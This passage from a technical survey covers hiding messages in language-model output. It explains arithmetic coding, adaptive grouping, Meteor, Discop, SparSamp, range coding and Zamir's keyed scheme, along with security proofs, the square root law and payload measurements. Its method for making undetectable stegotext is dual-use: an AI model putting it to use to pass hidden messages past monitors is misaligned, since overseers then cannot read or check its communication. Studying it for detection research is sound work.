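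The settings can leave a larger trace. To make the text read better, Ziegler and colleagues usually kept only the 300 most probable tokens at each position. Suppose the discarded tokens together had 5 per cent of the probability. A covertext of 100 tokens drawn from the full distribution would contain at least one of them 99 per cent of the time, while a stegotext never would. The warden can use this difference only if ordinary text in the same channel isn't generated with the same cut-off. *Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding* (2020) adjusts the cut-off at each position to keep the divergence below a set limit.

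Other methods deliberately distort the model's distribution to hide more bits. In *OD-Stega*, Huang, Just and colleagues (2024) proved that raising the temperature hides the most bits for a given KL divergence. The resulting text contains too many unlikely words.

### Adaptive grouping

*Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) returns to bins but makes new ones for every token, a method called adaptive dynamic grouping (ADG). The hider sorts the tokens into groups of nearly equal total probability, and the message bits determine which group he uses. If he can split that group evenly again, he does so and hides more bits. He then draws a token at random from the final group, in proportion to the model's probabilities.

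For "So long and thanks for", ADG would put "all" and "that" in one group, with a total probability of 0.52, and "the" and "your" in the other, with 0.48. One bit of the message picks the group, so each group comes up half the time. The probability of "all" drops from 0.44 to 0.423, and that of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.344. The KL divergence is about 0.001 bits, compared with 0.25 bits for the crude two-bit code, which hides twice as much in this word.

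The largest token probability limits the number of groups ADG can form. If one token has more than half the probability, two equal groups are impossible, so ADG hides nothing at that position and samples normally. It therefore avoids altering nearly forced words, where bins and Huffman coding distort word choice the most.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the divergence is zero if the groups have exactly equal total probabilities. Real word probabilities can rarely be split that evenly, so a small deviation remains. Later schemes preserve the distribution exactly.

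Zhang and colleagues also compared the main methods on word-level models that they had trained themselves. These are some of their results for news text:

| Method | Payload (bits per word) | KL divergence (bits per word) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed bins | 3.00 | 2.59 |
| Huffman, 8 most probable words | 2.52 | 1.37 |
| Huffman, 32 most probable words | 3.87 | 0.84 |
| Patient-Huffman, strictest setting | 0.81 | 0.26 |
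| Arithmetic coding, 300 most probable words | 5.13 | 0.25 |
| ADG | 5.65 | 0.03 |

The Huffman figures are much higher than Dai and Cai's 0.12 bits, probably in large part because Zhang and colleagues kept only a few words at each position, while Dai and Cai built the code from the whole vocabulary. Discarding words probably also causes most of arithmetic coding's divergence. ADG has by far the lowest divergence, 0.027 bits before rounding, but this is still nearly twice the divergence in the three-token example, where 500 tokens brought both error rates below 6 per cent.

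### Copying ranks

*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) describes Calgacus, a method for hiding one readable text inside another without turning it into bits. The hider runs the secret text through a model and records each token's rank, which is 1 for the model's most probable choice, 2 for the second most probable, and so on. The hider then gives the model a different prompt and, at each position, writes the token with the recorded rank. In one example, a text attacking Julius Caesar becomes a recipe for roast boar with the same number of tokens. A receiver who has the model and the prompt can recover the ranks and rebuild the secret text.

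The ranks come from the secret text, so they don't depend on how certain the model is at each point in the new one. After a sentence about Britain that ends in "Gaius Julius", Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, gives "Caesar" a probability above 95 per cent. A Calgacus text continues with "Caesar" only if the next rank on the list is 1. Norelli and Bronstein found that only about 40 per cent of the tokens in a 1,300-token *Economist* article had rank 1.

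They treat the ranks as roughly random. If so, where the model is 95 per cent sure of the next token, a stegotext uses a different token about 60 per cent of the time, and ordinary model output does so only 5 per cent of the time. Each such place in an innocent text gives, on average, about 1 bit of evidence against a message, roughly 70 times as much as a token in the Huffman example. The warden doesn't know the secret prompt, but that probably matters little for words like "Caesar", which the visible text is enough to predict.

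The probability of the text as a whole is a weaker clue. Norelli and Bronstein collected 1,000 Reddit posts, cut to 85 tokens each, and hid each of three posts in 100 different texts. The stegotexts were less probable on average than the posts hidden in them, and the same was true with a second model, Phi-3. But the stegotexts' probabilities were within the range of real posts, and a warden has no original to compare them with. Calgacus is easier to detect when the secret is hard to predict. The tokens in a string of random-looking characters have very high ranks, so the text that carries the string is gibberish.

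### Fluent or statistically normal

Text can read well and still be statistically abnormal. Suppose a hider has 100 choices like the one after "So long and thanks for" and, to be safe, always writes the most probable word. Ordinary sampling would produce an average surprise of 1.75 bits per word, but this text averages only 1.18. Over 100 words, that difference makes the text more than seven standard deviations too predictable.

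*VAE-Stega* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) named this conflict the Psic effect, short for "perceptual-imperceptibility and statistical-imperceptibility conflict". *On Information Hiding in Natural Language Systems* (2022) describes it as a trade-off in which the better a stegotext passes with human readers, the worse it does on statistical tests.

In Zhang and colleagues' results for Huffman coding, text that carried nearly four times as much hidden data was harder to detect, because the hider could choose from more words and so excluded fewer ordinary ones. When the hider could choose only between the two most probable words, each word carried 1 bit, and the KL divergence from the model was 2.34 bits. With 32 words to choose from, the payload rose to 3.87 bits per word, the divergence fell to 0.84 bits, and a trained classifier became less accurate.

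Ziegler and colleagues asked people whether a generated sentence was a likely continuation of a news article. Stegotexts made with arithmetic coding did as well as the real next sentence only at a temperature of 0.4, with a payload of about 1 bit per word. The divergence was lowest at a temperature of 1 and about 4 bits per word, but at that setting the sentences no longer did as well with readers as the real ones. Readers rated Huffman coding slightly higher than arithmetic coding, though the difference could have been due to chance. The statistics for Huffman coding were clearly worse.

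Some methods also recode the message to improve the prose. *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography* (2024) recodes the bits so they contain more runs of zeros, because a 0 always leads to the more probable branch of its Huffman code. This probably brings the text closer to the model's distribution where one word is nearly certain, but it can make likely words too common where the model has many good options.

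Text drawn from GPT-2's full distribution often read badly, so someone hiding a message had to choose between fluent sentences and normal statistics. Better models ease this conflict because text drawn from their full distribution already reads well.

How odd the statistics look also depends on whether the warden compares the text with human writing or with the model's ordinary output. Dai and Cai separate the two comparisons with an inequality:

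TV(human, stegotext) ≤ TV(human, model) + TV(model, stegotext)

Only the last term comes from the hidden message. When that term is as small as it is with ADG, a warden who compares a suspect text with human writing may learn little more than that a machine wrote it.

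## Can a message be hidden with no statistical trace at all?

Adaptive grouping leaves a small trace because a hider can rarely split a model's word probabilities into exactly equal groups. Several newer methods avoid this problem by producing stegotexts that provably follow the same distribution as the model's ordinary output, though the proofs assume conditions that a real hider may not meet.

### Two definitions of security

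*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) measures a scheme's security by the KL divergence between the distributions of covertexts (P) and stegotexts (Q). A scheme is perfectly secure if D(P‖Q) = 0, and ε-secure if D(P‖Q) ≤ ε.

At zero divergence, no test can beat guessing, however much computing power the warden has. If the divergence ε for a whole text is 0.01 bits, Pinsker's inequality limits his accuracy to about 53 per cent. If he also never flags an innocent text, he misses at least 2^(−ε), or 99.3 per cent, of the stegotexts.

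Wang and Moulin note in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that the few earlier schemes with perfect security had a vanishing rate, meaning that the hidden bits per symbol shrank towards zero. They proved that a much higher rate is possible when the covertext consists of independent symbols from one distribution and the sender and receiver share a secret rearrangement of the code.

Hopper and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a definition that considers only the tests a warden could actually run. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, describe it as a game. The warden first draws as many innocent samples from the channel as he likes. Then he submits messages of his own choosing to a device. The device either hides them in stegotexts or ignores them and returns innocent samples of the same length, and he has to say which. His advantage is

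|Pr(he answers "stegotext" when the device hides messages) − Pr(he answers "stegotext" when it doesn't)|

A scheme is secure if this advantage is negligible for every warden whose computing time grows no faster than some power of the key length k. "Negligible" means that, as k grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every higher power of 1/k. The advantage is like total variation, but limited to efficient tests.

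Under this definition, the accomplices need only a short key, because a pseudorandom generator can stretch it into a long stream of numbers that no efficient program can tell from truly random ones. Hopper and colleagues have to assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography rests on the same assumption. *Public key steganography* points out that under Cachin's definition, by contrast, two people with no shared secret can't communicate securely, because a warden with unlimited computing power could work out anything the receiver could.

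### Choosing among innocent samples

Hopper and colleagues proved that an existing method, rejection sampling, can meet their definition. Suppose the sender posts pictures from a video camera pointed at a busy street. A function that depends on a key he shares with the receiver assigns every possible picture a label of 0 or 1, apparently at random. To send a 1, the sender takes a picture and posts it if its label is 1. Otherwise, he takes one more and posts that, whatever its label. The receiver computes the labels to read the bits, and an error-correcting code repairs the wrong ones.

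Every picture is real, and the labels look random to anyone without the key, so choosing by label doesn't favour any particular picture. This depends on the limit of two draws. If two words have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the two-draw rule still produces them exactly 70 and 30 per cent of the time. If the sender kept drawing for much longer in the hope of a matching label, the likelier word would appear only about 60 per cent of the time.

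The method struggles when the channel is predictable, because the second draw helps only if it differs from the first:

chance that a bit arrives correctly = 1/2 + (chance that the two draws differ)/4

Hopper and colleagues therefore require every outcome to have a probability below one half. Researchers express this condition as a min-entropy above 1 bit, where min-entropy is log₂(1/p) and p is the probability of the most likely outcome. Each message bit then has a probability of more than 5/8 of arriving correctly.

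Language often fails this condition. In Yan and Murawaki's "coli" example, the most likely token has a probability of 99.5 per cent. Two draws differ only about 1 per cent of the time, so the receiver gets the right bit 50.25 per cent of the time. Even the 0.7/0.3 choice conveys only about 0.03 bits this way, although its entropy is 0.88 bits. The sender could raise the entropy by treating whole sentences as single draws, but two draws convey at most about 0.19 bits, so the sender would need more than five sentences per bit.

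In *Shimmer*, Bai, Pang and colleagues (2025) consider it almost impossible to apply these early constructions directly to current language models because the models' entropy is so low. In *Meteor*, Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues name the entropy requirement as one of two obstacles to practical steganography. The other was that nobody had a good way to sample from realistic channels such as ordinary text.

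### What a language model supplies

Hopper and colleagues assume a perfect sampler, one that makes independent draws and can go back to an earlier point and draw again. They call this assumption the weakest part of their constructions. A camera can take a second picture of a street, but the street will have changed by then. A person asked to write the same email twice will remember the first version, and a real warden could exploit the resemblance between the two. No one knows the full distribution of street scenes or emails, either.

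A language model removes both difficulties. The hider can rerun it from the same text as often as he likes, and each run gives the exact probability of every possible next token, so he doesn't have to keep drawing samples until he finds a suitable one.

Data compression shows why exact probabilities are enough to hide a message perfectly. A perfect compressor would turn typical texts into bits that look completely random. An encrypted message also looks random, so running the compressor backwards on it would produce a typical text. *SparSamp* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) credits this idea to Ross Anderson and explains that it could not be used until generative models arrived, because nobody had such a compressor for real media.

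A more direct method hides the message in the sampling step. Software can pick a token by dividing the line from 0 to 1 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities, as arithmetic coding does, and seeing where a random number r lands. The output follows the model's probabilities as long as r is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line. The hider therefore needs an r that looks uniformly random to the warden but encodes the message in a way the receiver can reverse.

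### Shifting a shared random number

Discop, a method by Ding and colleagues, gets such a number by shifting a random one. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) describes the simplest version. The sender and receiver use their key to generate the same random number r. To send a 0, the sender uses r. To send a 1, they use r + 1/2, and subtract 1 if the result reaches 1.

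Suppose token A has a probability of 0.7 and occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.7, and token B has the remaining 0.3.

| Shared number r | Token for a 0 | Token for a 1 | Does the bit get through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | A | A | No |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | A | B | Yes |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | A | A | No |
| 0.7 to 1 | B | A | Yes |

Adding up the rows in each token column gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, whichever bit the sender hides. The warden therefore sees exactly the same distribution as ordinary sampling, even if he chose the message himself. The receiver knows r, so when r is 0.3, he knows A means 0 and B means 1.

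In the first and third rows, the token is A whichever bit is being sent. The sender and receiver both know this in advance, so the sender writes A and saves his bit for the next token. A token carries a bit 60 per cent of the time, so the average payload is 0.6 bits per token, or 68 per cent of the 0.88 bits of entropy.

To send two bits at once, the sender uses four numbers spaced a quarter apart. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ numbers, which must all land on different tokens. If one token is very likely, several numbers land on it and the sender has to send fewer bits. Yan and Murawaki explain that the payload therefore depends mainly on the probability of the most likely token rather than on the full entropy. In their tests on GPT-2, this version used only 39 per cent of the entropy.

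A second version of Discop breaks each choice into a series of two-way choices arranged in a Huffman tree. For "So long and thanks for", the sender first chooses between "all" (0.44) and the other three words (0.56), then, if necessary, between "the" and the last two, and finally between "your" and "that". Each two-way choice carries, on average, twice the probability of its less likely branch:

2 × 0.44 + 2 × 0.23 + 2 × 0.08 = 1.50 bits

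That is 86 per cent of this word's 1.75 bits of entropy. On GPT-2 the tree version reached 95 per cent, but because it builds a new tree for every token, it hid only 44 bits a second, compared with 218 without the tree.

### Meteor

In arithmetic coding, the encrypted message itself is the number that picks the tokens. Kaptchuk and colleagues saw a danger in using the same bits for several tokens. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.7, and a hider writes A because the message, read as a fraction, is below 0.7. If he reused the same fraction whenever he faced the same probabilities, he would write A every time.

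At each step of Meteor, the sender encrypts the next message bits with fresh pseudorandom bits from the key, flipping a message bit wherever the key bit is 1, and reads the result as a fraction. If every fraction in the chosen token's stretch begins with the same binary digits, the receiver learns those digits and reverses the flips. In the 0.7/0.3 example, every number in B's stretch begins with a 1, so B conveys one bit. A's stretch contains numbers that begin with 0 and others that begin with 1, so A conveys nothing. The payload averages 0.3 bits per token, about a third of the entropy.

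An A does rule out some messages, but Meteor can't carry that partial information forward. Bai and colleagues explain that removing the disguise scatters the remaining messages instead of leaving them in one range. Their method, Shimmer, adds a random number and wraps round at 1, which keeps the remaining messages in a range that the next token can narrow further. Bai and colleagues report that sorting the tokens so that those with similar stretches lie together also raises Meteor's payload by 20 to 25 per cent.

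Wang and colleagues argue that arithmetic coding doesn't need the repair. They are right if precision is unlimited, because an encrypted message is then equally likely to lie anywhere in the range that remains after each token. This no longer holds on a computer, which has to round the numbers.

Kaptchuk and colleagues proved that any efficient warden who could detect Meteor could also break its pseudorandom generator. But Meteor rounds probabilities too, and measurements of the effect differ widely. With sorting, on GPT-2's full distribution, Yan and Murawaki found a divergence of 0.04 bits per token, while Wang and colleagues found about a millionth of a bit. Differences in numerical precision probably explain most of the gap.

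### Couplings

A mathematical result describes every possible perfectly secure method. Picture a table with a row for each message and a column for each token, whose entries are the probabilities of the pairs. The rows must add up to the probabilities of the messages and the columns to the model's probabilities. Any table that satisfies both conditions is a coupling. Here is one for a single encrypted bit and the two tokens A and B:

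| Message | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

To send a 0, the sender always writes A. To send a 1, he writes A 40 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent of the time. The column totals guarantee that the warden sees A and B at their usual rates. If the receiver sees B, he knows that the message is 1. If he sees A, the probability that the message is 0 rises to 71 per cent. On average he learns 0.40 bits.

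A table with 0.35 under A and 0.15 under B in both rows would be just as secure, but the receiver would learn nothing from the token. Its probability is spread more evenly, so its entropy is higher, at 1.88 bits compared with 1.49. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) sets out the general theorems. A method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, and the perfectly secure methods that send the most information come from the coupling with the lowest entropy.

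A longer message lets the token carry more information. If there are ten equally likely messages, the sender can assign seven to A and three to B. The message then determines the token completely, and the token conveys its full 0.88 bits. After an A, seven messages remain possible, and the sender divides those among the options for the next token.

De Witt and colleagues' iMEC method repeats this process until the receiver knows the message. Finding the lowest-entropy coupling is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast exact method for large tables. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* notes that the best approximation may exceed the minimum by up to 1 bit, which reduces the payload at every step. iMEC used 71 per cent of the entropy in Yan and Murawaki's test on GPT-2 and 69 to 77 per cent in Wang and colleagues' tests. The receiver also gets an occasional bit wrong.

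### Using nearly all the entropy

SparSamp, the method of Wang and colleagues, also shifts a shared random number, but it keeps track of messages that lead to the same token. If N messages are still possible and the sender's is number k, counting from 0, he samples with

r + k/N, minus 1 if the result reaches 1

In their example, tokens a, b, c and d have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the sender wants to hide the bits 111, which is message 7 of eight, counting from 0. With r = 0.575, the formula gives 0.45, which selects c. Messages 110 and 000 would also have selected c, so the receiver now has three possible messages left.

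For the next token, the sender numbers those three messages from 0 to 2 and spaces them a third apart. His message is now number 1, so he adds 1/3 to a new r of 0.754 and drops the whole number to get 0.087, which falls in the model's range for the token "a". The other two messages would have given different tokens, so the receiver knows the message is 111.

Because r is uniform, the shifted number is uniform too, so SparSamp does not change the model's token probabilities. It loses some payload because the last token of each chunk can usually distinguish more messages than remain. It used 27.5 per cent of GPT-2's entropy with two-bit chunks, but 97.4 per cent with 64-bit chunks and 99.5 per cent with 1,023-bit chunks. It hardly slows the model down, producing 132 tokens a second compared with 134 for ordinary sampling.

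Yan and Murawaki avoid chunks with a method they call rotation range coding. The sender treats the whole n-bit message as a number between 0 and 2ⁿ. Before each token he moves it by a random offset, wrapping round at the end of the current range. The shifted number is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, so it picks each token with exactly the model's probability, and the rounding error of plain range coding disappears. The range then shrinks to the chosen token's share:

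width of the range = 2ⁿ × the product of the probabilities of the tokens so far

The sender can always stop once the width is down to 1. The receiver finds the final range from the tokens, then undoes the offsets in reverse order to recover the message. Both need to know the message's length beforehand.

Yan and Murawaki compared the main methods by hiding 128-bit messages in 1,000 texts per method, using each model's full vocabulary at a temperature of 1.

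| Method | KL divergence on GPT-2 (bits per token) | Entropy used, GPT-2 | Entropy used, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 0.002 | 99.8% | 100.3% |
| Meteor | 0.042 | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| Meteor with sorting | 0.041 | 82.1% | 81.8% |
| iMEC | 0 | 71.4% | 72.4% |
| Discop | 0 | 39.3% | 43.0% |
| Discop with a Huffman tree | 0 | 95.2% | 95.7% |
| SparSamp | 0 | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| Rotation range coding | 0 | 100.0% | 101.4% |

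The zeros follow from the mathematical proofs. The figures above 100 per cent come from random variation in a limited number of texts. Yan and Murawaki argue that range coding makes full use of entropy, and their measurements support this, but they do not prove it rigorously.

Perfect hiding no longer requires much text. Range coding carried 5.93 bits per token on GPT-2, so a 128-bit message fits in about 22 tokens. On Llama 2 7B, a larger model with lower-entropy predictions, it carried 3.57 bits per token, so the same message would need about 36 tokens.

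### Hiding without sharing the prompt

The receiver normally needs both the prompt and the model to recompute the token probabilities. Zamir (2024), in *Excuse me, sir?*, removes that requirement by building on a watermark he developed with Christ and Gunn.

The scheme treats each token as a series of binary digits. If the model gives the next digit a probability p of being 1, the sender takes a uniform number u from the keyed stream and writes 1 when u is at most p. This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. The receiver doesn't know p, but he can calculate a score from the digit and u alone:

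ln(1/u) if the digit is 1, and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0

The score averages 1 for unrelated text. For text written with this stream, it averages 1 plus 0.69 times the entropy of the choice in bits, or about 1.61 for a 0.7/0.3 choice. No one can detect this difference without the key.

The sender hides each bit by using one of two keyed streams, one for 0 and the other for 1. The receiver adds up the scores under both until one total is well above what chance would produce. The sender can make the same calculation, so he knows when the receiver can read the bit and he can move on to the next. Waiting for near certainty would take a lot of text, so Zamir accepts some mistakes and corrects them with an error-correcting code. The payload then grows in proportion to the length of the text. In one example, Llama 2 writes a student's email to a professor, and about 150 words of it hide the user's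 two initials.

Under Zamir's definition of undetectability, the warden may send any number of prompts to the original model and the suspect one, choosing each in light of earlier answers, and still no efficient test may have more than a negligible advantage in telling them apart. If the key fixed every choice, the same prompt would always get the same answer, and the warden could detect the scheme by repeating prompts. The sender therefore begins each answer with ordinary random sampling until its entropy matches the length of the key. This opening is almost certain never to recur, and the scheme uses it to generate new random numbers for the rest of the answer. With a 128-bit key and 3.5 bits of entropy per token, the opening takes about 37 tokens, and the scheme needs some more text to help the receiver find where the opening ends, so short or highly predictable answers can't carry a message.

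### What the theorems exclude

If the random numbers are truly random and the calculations exact, a perfectly secure stegotext has the same distribution as the model's ordinary output. Any statistic a detector could compute then also has the same distribution for both, including word frequencies, perplexity and the output of a neural network trained on millions of labelled examples. The detector will flag the same share of stegotexts as of ordinary texts, so its AUROC will be 0.5 however much training data it has.

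Real schemes generate their random numbers from a short key, so for them the theorems rule out only efficient tests. A warden with unlimited time could try every key and look for one that turns the text into a sensible message. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

Experiments agree with the proofs. Three neural detectors that Wang and colleagues trained on SparSamp had error rates between 49.6 and 50.1 per cent. Yan and Murawaki's detectors were between 47.6 and 52.6 per cent accurate against SparSamp and range coding. Poor detectors would give similar results, so the proofs are much better evidence than the tests.

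The proofs assume that the sender and receiver share a key that the warden doesn't have, and that every token of every text uses fresh random numbers. If a sender restarted Discop's random number stream with the same prompt and message, Discop would produce the same text again, which ordinary sampling would almost never do unless the text was very short.

The sender must also sample from the exact distribution that produced the innocent texts, including the same temperature and cut-offs, and the receiver must reproduce that distribution to decode the message. The theorems can be true even if working systems don't meet all these conditions.

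The theorems also depend on what counts as innocent text. Hopper and colleagues allow any channel, including a person writing emails. Bai and colleagues define security against the output of the same model, and Wang and colleagues say that the aim has shifted from matching natural material to matching AI output. A warden may therefore still recognise the text as machine-written, or wonder why a prisoner is sending it. The theorems show only that he has no advantage in deciding whether the model's text carries a message.

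A text's length can also reveal that it contains a hidden message. Hopper and colleagues compare stegotexts with innocent samples of the same length, as does Yan and Murawaki's proof. Yan and Murawaki's range coding stops when the message is complete, which may be in the middle of a sentence. SparSamp continues with ordinary sampling after the message is complete until the model ends the text, so the length doesn't reveal that a message is hidden.

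None of this protects the message from an active warden. Zamir acknowledges that his scheme isn't very robust to editing. Methods that recompute the exact token probabilities are even more fragile, because changing one word alters the probabilities of everything after it.

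## How much can be hidden before it becomes detectable?

A scheme that copies a model's distribution exactly can hide bits in every token without giving the warden any evidence. Any other scheme leaves a little evidence wherever it hides bits, so the hider has to leave most of a long text unused, and the amount he can safely hide grows much more slowly than the length of the text.

### The square root law

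In the three-token Huffman example, the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but tokens that carry a message follow probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A text of 10,000 tokens with no hidden message contains about 2,000 Cs, with a standard deviation of 40. If every token carries part of a message, the text contains about 2,500 Cs, far too many to be chance. But if the hider uses only 139 tokens, scattered at secret positions, he adds about seven Cs, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation.

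Under the square root law, the payload that can be hidden at a fixed risk of detection grows with the square root of the text's length. In a text 100 times as long, the standard deviation is only ten times as large, so the hider can use only ten times as many tokens. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cover four times as large as another, which can hold only twice as many hidden bits.

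Counting Cs is just one test, but KL divergence limits every test. Suppose the hider uses a fraction f of the tokens and the warden doesn't know which. If P is the model's distribution and Q the distribution of tokens that carry a message, each token in the text follows the mixture

M = P + f × (Q − P)

For small f, the divergence per token, in bits, is

D(P‖M) ≈ 0.72 × f² × sum of (Q − P)²/P over all tokens

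The fraction is squared because hiding makes some tokens more likely and others less likely by the same total amount, so the terms proportional to f cancel. The sum is 0.0208 in the example, which gives 0.0150 × f² bits per token, or 0.0150 × n × f² for a text of n tokens. To keep that total constant, f must be proportional to 1/√n, so the number of tokens used, n × f, grows in proportion to √n.

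Suppose the hider wants no detector to be more than 55 per cent accurate. The total variation can then be at most 0.1, and Pinsker's inequality guarantees this if the divergence for the whole text is no more than 0.029 bits (0.02 nats). Each token used for hiding carries 1.5 bits on average, so the payload is about 2.08 × √n bits. The last column of the table gives the limit for a distribution-preserving scheme, which is the text's entropy.

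| Tokens in the text | Tokens used by Huffman coding | Bits hidden by Huffman coding | Bits hidden by a distribution-preserving scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 21 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 139 | 208 | 14,850 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,386 | 2,080 | 1,485,000 |

Pinsker's inequality is slightly cautious. With these Huffman payloads, the best possible test would be right about 54 per cent of the time.

Keeping the positions secret matters a great deal, because a warden who knew them could ignore all the other tokens and get 0.0145 bits of evidence from each used token. The hider would then reach his limit after two tokens, or 3 hidden bits, no matter how long the text was.

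Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, notes that keeping the positions secret also requires a long key. Describing 139 random positions among 10,000 takes about 1,050 bits, five times the payload. Other ways of choosing positions need shorter keys, but Ker cites a proof that the key must still grow at least in proportion to the message. The proof applies to wardens with unlimited computing power, and against an ordinary warden the sender can use a pseudorandom generator to choose the positions from a short key.

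Ker states the law as a theorem about covers made of n independent random bits. If the number of bits used grows faster than √n, some detector eventually becomes almost perfectly accurate. If it grows more slowly, every detector eventually does little better than guessing. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extended the proof to sequences in which each element depends on the one before.

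In model-written text, a token can depend on everything before it. The derivation still works for steered sampling, because the mixture formula holds at each position given the text so far, and the divergences can be added across positions. A warden or hider can calculate the constant in front of √n from the model's probabilities. It depends on the sum of (Q − P)²/P, the Fisher information, which Ker found very demanding to estimate for real images.

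### Tests on images and exceptions to the law

Researchers tested the law on images before anyone applied it to language models. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), Ker, Pevný and colleagues used three hiding methods and four detectors on images of different sizes, and the results agreed closely with the law.

For adaptive methods, *Payload Scaling for Adaptive Steganography* found the expected scaling only when the researchers carefully cropped images to keep the same mix of easy and difficult places to hide data. Planolles and colleagues similarly note that a uniform picture is much less safe for hiding data than a textured one of the same size. Text also varies in this way, since two passages of equal length can differ greatly in how much choice of words they allow.

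Some versions of the law add a logarithmic factor, so the safe payload grows as √n × log n. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) attributes this factor to the absence of noise between sender and receiver. If the receiver gets an exact copy, the choice of which elements to change can carry information. A thousand changes among a million pixels can be arranged in about 2^11,400 ways, so a perfect code could convey roughly 11 bits per change. With ten thousand changes among 100 million pixels, it could convey nearly 15. Planolles and colleagues use the version with the logarithmic factor for adaptive hiding. Under that version, the safe payload of a 1,024 × 1,024 image is five times that of a 256 × 256 image, although the larger image has 16 times as many pixels.

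For images, El-Arsh and colleagues calculated payload limits far below the payloads of practical hiding methods. They explain that their limits assume the best possible detector, while researchers had tested the practical methods against existing detectors. A payload can therefore exceed the theoretical limit and still go undetected for years, until someone builds a better detector.

The law isn't universal, however. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) advises taking it "with a pinch of salt" because researchers disagree about which models of steganography are realistic. Sobers and colleagues mention a method by Craver and Yu that hides an amount proportional to n by selecting which parts of the cover to overwrite. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) still treats the law as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect schemes.

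### Why distribution-preserving schemes escape the law

The Huffman scheme can safely hide 208 bits in 10,000 tokens, while a distribution-preserving scheme can hide about 14,850 in the same text. The figures differ because the square root law applies only when tokens that carry a message follow a different distribution (Q) from ordinary tokens (P), a condition stated in Ker's theorem for Markov chains. If Q equals P, the sum of (Q − P)²/P is zero and f can be 1 at any length. The payload is then limited only by the text's entropy, which grows in proportion to its length.

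Filler, Ker and Fridrich knew that perfect schemes escape the square root law, but they thought it unlikely that anyone would build one for complex covers such as digital media. Language models have made it possible for text, but only to the extent that the hider's model matches the innocent texts in the channel. If those texts come from people, or from the same model at another temperature, evidence of the hidden message builds up with every token.

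The square root law also means that a fixed number of bits per token describes an imperfect scheme's capacity poorly. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) defines secure capacity as the highest rate at which the risk of detection and the receiver's error rate can both shrink to zero as the cover grows. By that definition, a scheme that obeys the law has a capacity of zero bits per token. It can still hide a message of any size in a long enough text, but the number of bits per token falls as the text gets longer.

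Even a very small distortion eventually matters. Yan and Murawaki measured adaptive grouping at 4.81 bits per token on GPT-2, with a divergence of just 0.00016 bits per token. A hider could use every token for about 180 tokens, and hide about 870 bits, before exceeding 0.029 bits of divergence. After that he would have to start skipping tokens. If r is the payload per used token and D the divergence per used token,

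safe payload ≈ r × √(0.029 × n / D)

This gives roughly 6,500 bits in 10,000 tokens and 65,000 in a million. A distribution-preserving scheme could hide about 59,000 and 5.9 million.

The formula uses the divergence per token, but some papers report a different quantity under a similar name. Yan and colleagues describe a text-level version that converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the two collections as if both followed bell curves. This version can help rank methods, but it doesn't measure how fast evidence accumulates with each token.

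### Measured capacity

Measured payloads vary by a factor of more than 30, mostly because the models and their settings differ. The table gives the number of tokens needed for a 128-bit message at each rate.

| Model | Temperature and cut-off | Method | Bits per token | Tokens for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1, none | Range coding | 5.93 | 22 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1, none | Range coding | 4.70 | 27 |
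| Llama 2 7B | 1, none | Range coding | 3.57 | 36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.1, top-p 0.95 | Repeated halving | 2.8 | 46 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.1, top-p 0.95 | Repeated halving | 0.9 | 142 |
| ChatGLM2-6B, 4-bit | 0.8, top-p 0.8 | Arithmetic coding | 0.26 | 483 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 0.8, top-p 0.8 | Arithmetic coding | 0.18 | 716 |

The range-coding figures come from Yan and Murawaki. Their scheme used essentially all the entropy for messages of 32 to 8,192 bits, as expected of a scheme that isn't subject to the square root law.

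The two middle rows come from *L2 · M = C2 Large Language Models Are Covert Channels* (Gaure, Koffas and colleagues, 2025). Its scheme resembles adaptive grouping, but it repeatedly halves the set of possible tokens, hiding one bit each time, until no acceptable split remains. Requiring the groups to be more equal makes the message harder to detect, but fewer tokens can then carry it.

Gaure and colleagues assumed a warden who knows the exact model and settings, adds up how surprising each token was, and compares the total with the model's entropy. They counted a text as detected if a difference that large would occur by chance less than one time in a million. In texts of 1,000 tokens, the hider could use about 0.9 bits per token on Llama and 2.8 on GPT-2 without a large risk of detection. Llama's entropy at these settings averaged only about 1.15 bits per token, so the hider was using more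 than three-quarters of it.

These rates may overstate how much can be hidden undetected, since the test looks at only one statistic and the one-in-a-million threshold is very strict. When Gaure and colleagues drew on about a million of Llama's token distributions, the test results were still slightly abnormal at 0.46 bits per token. But they also point out that a real warden would rarely know the exact model and its settings.

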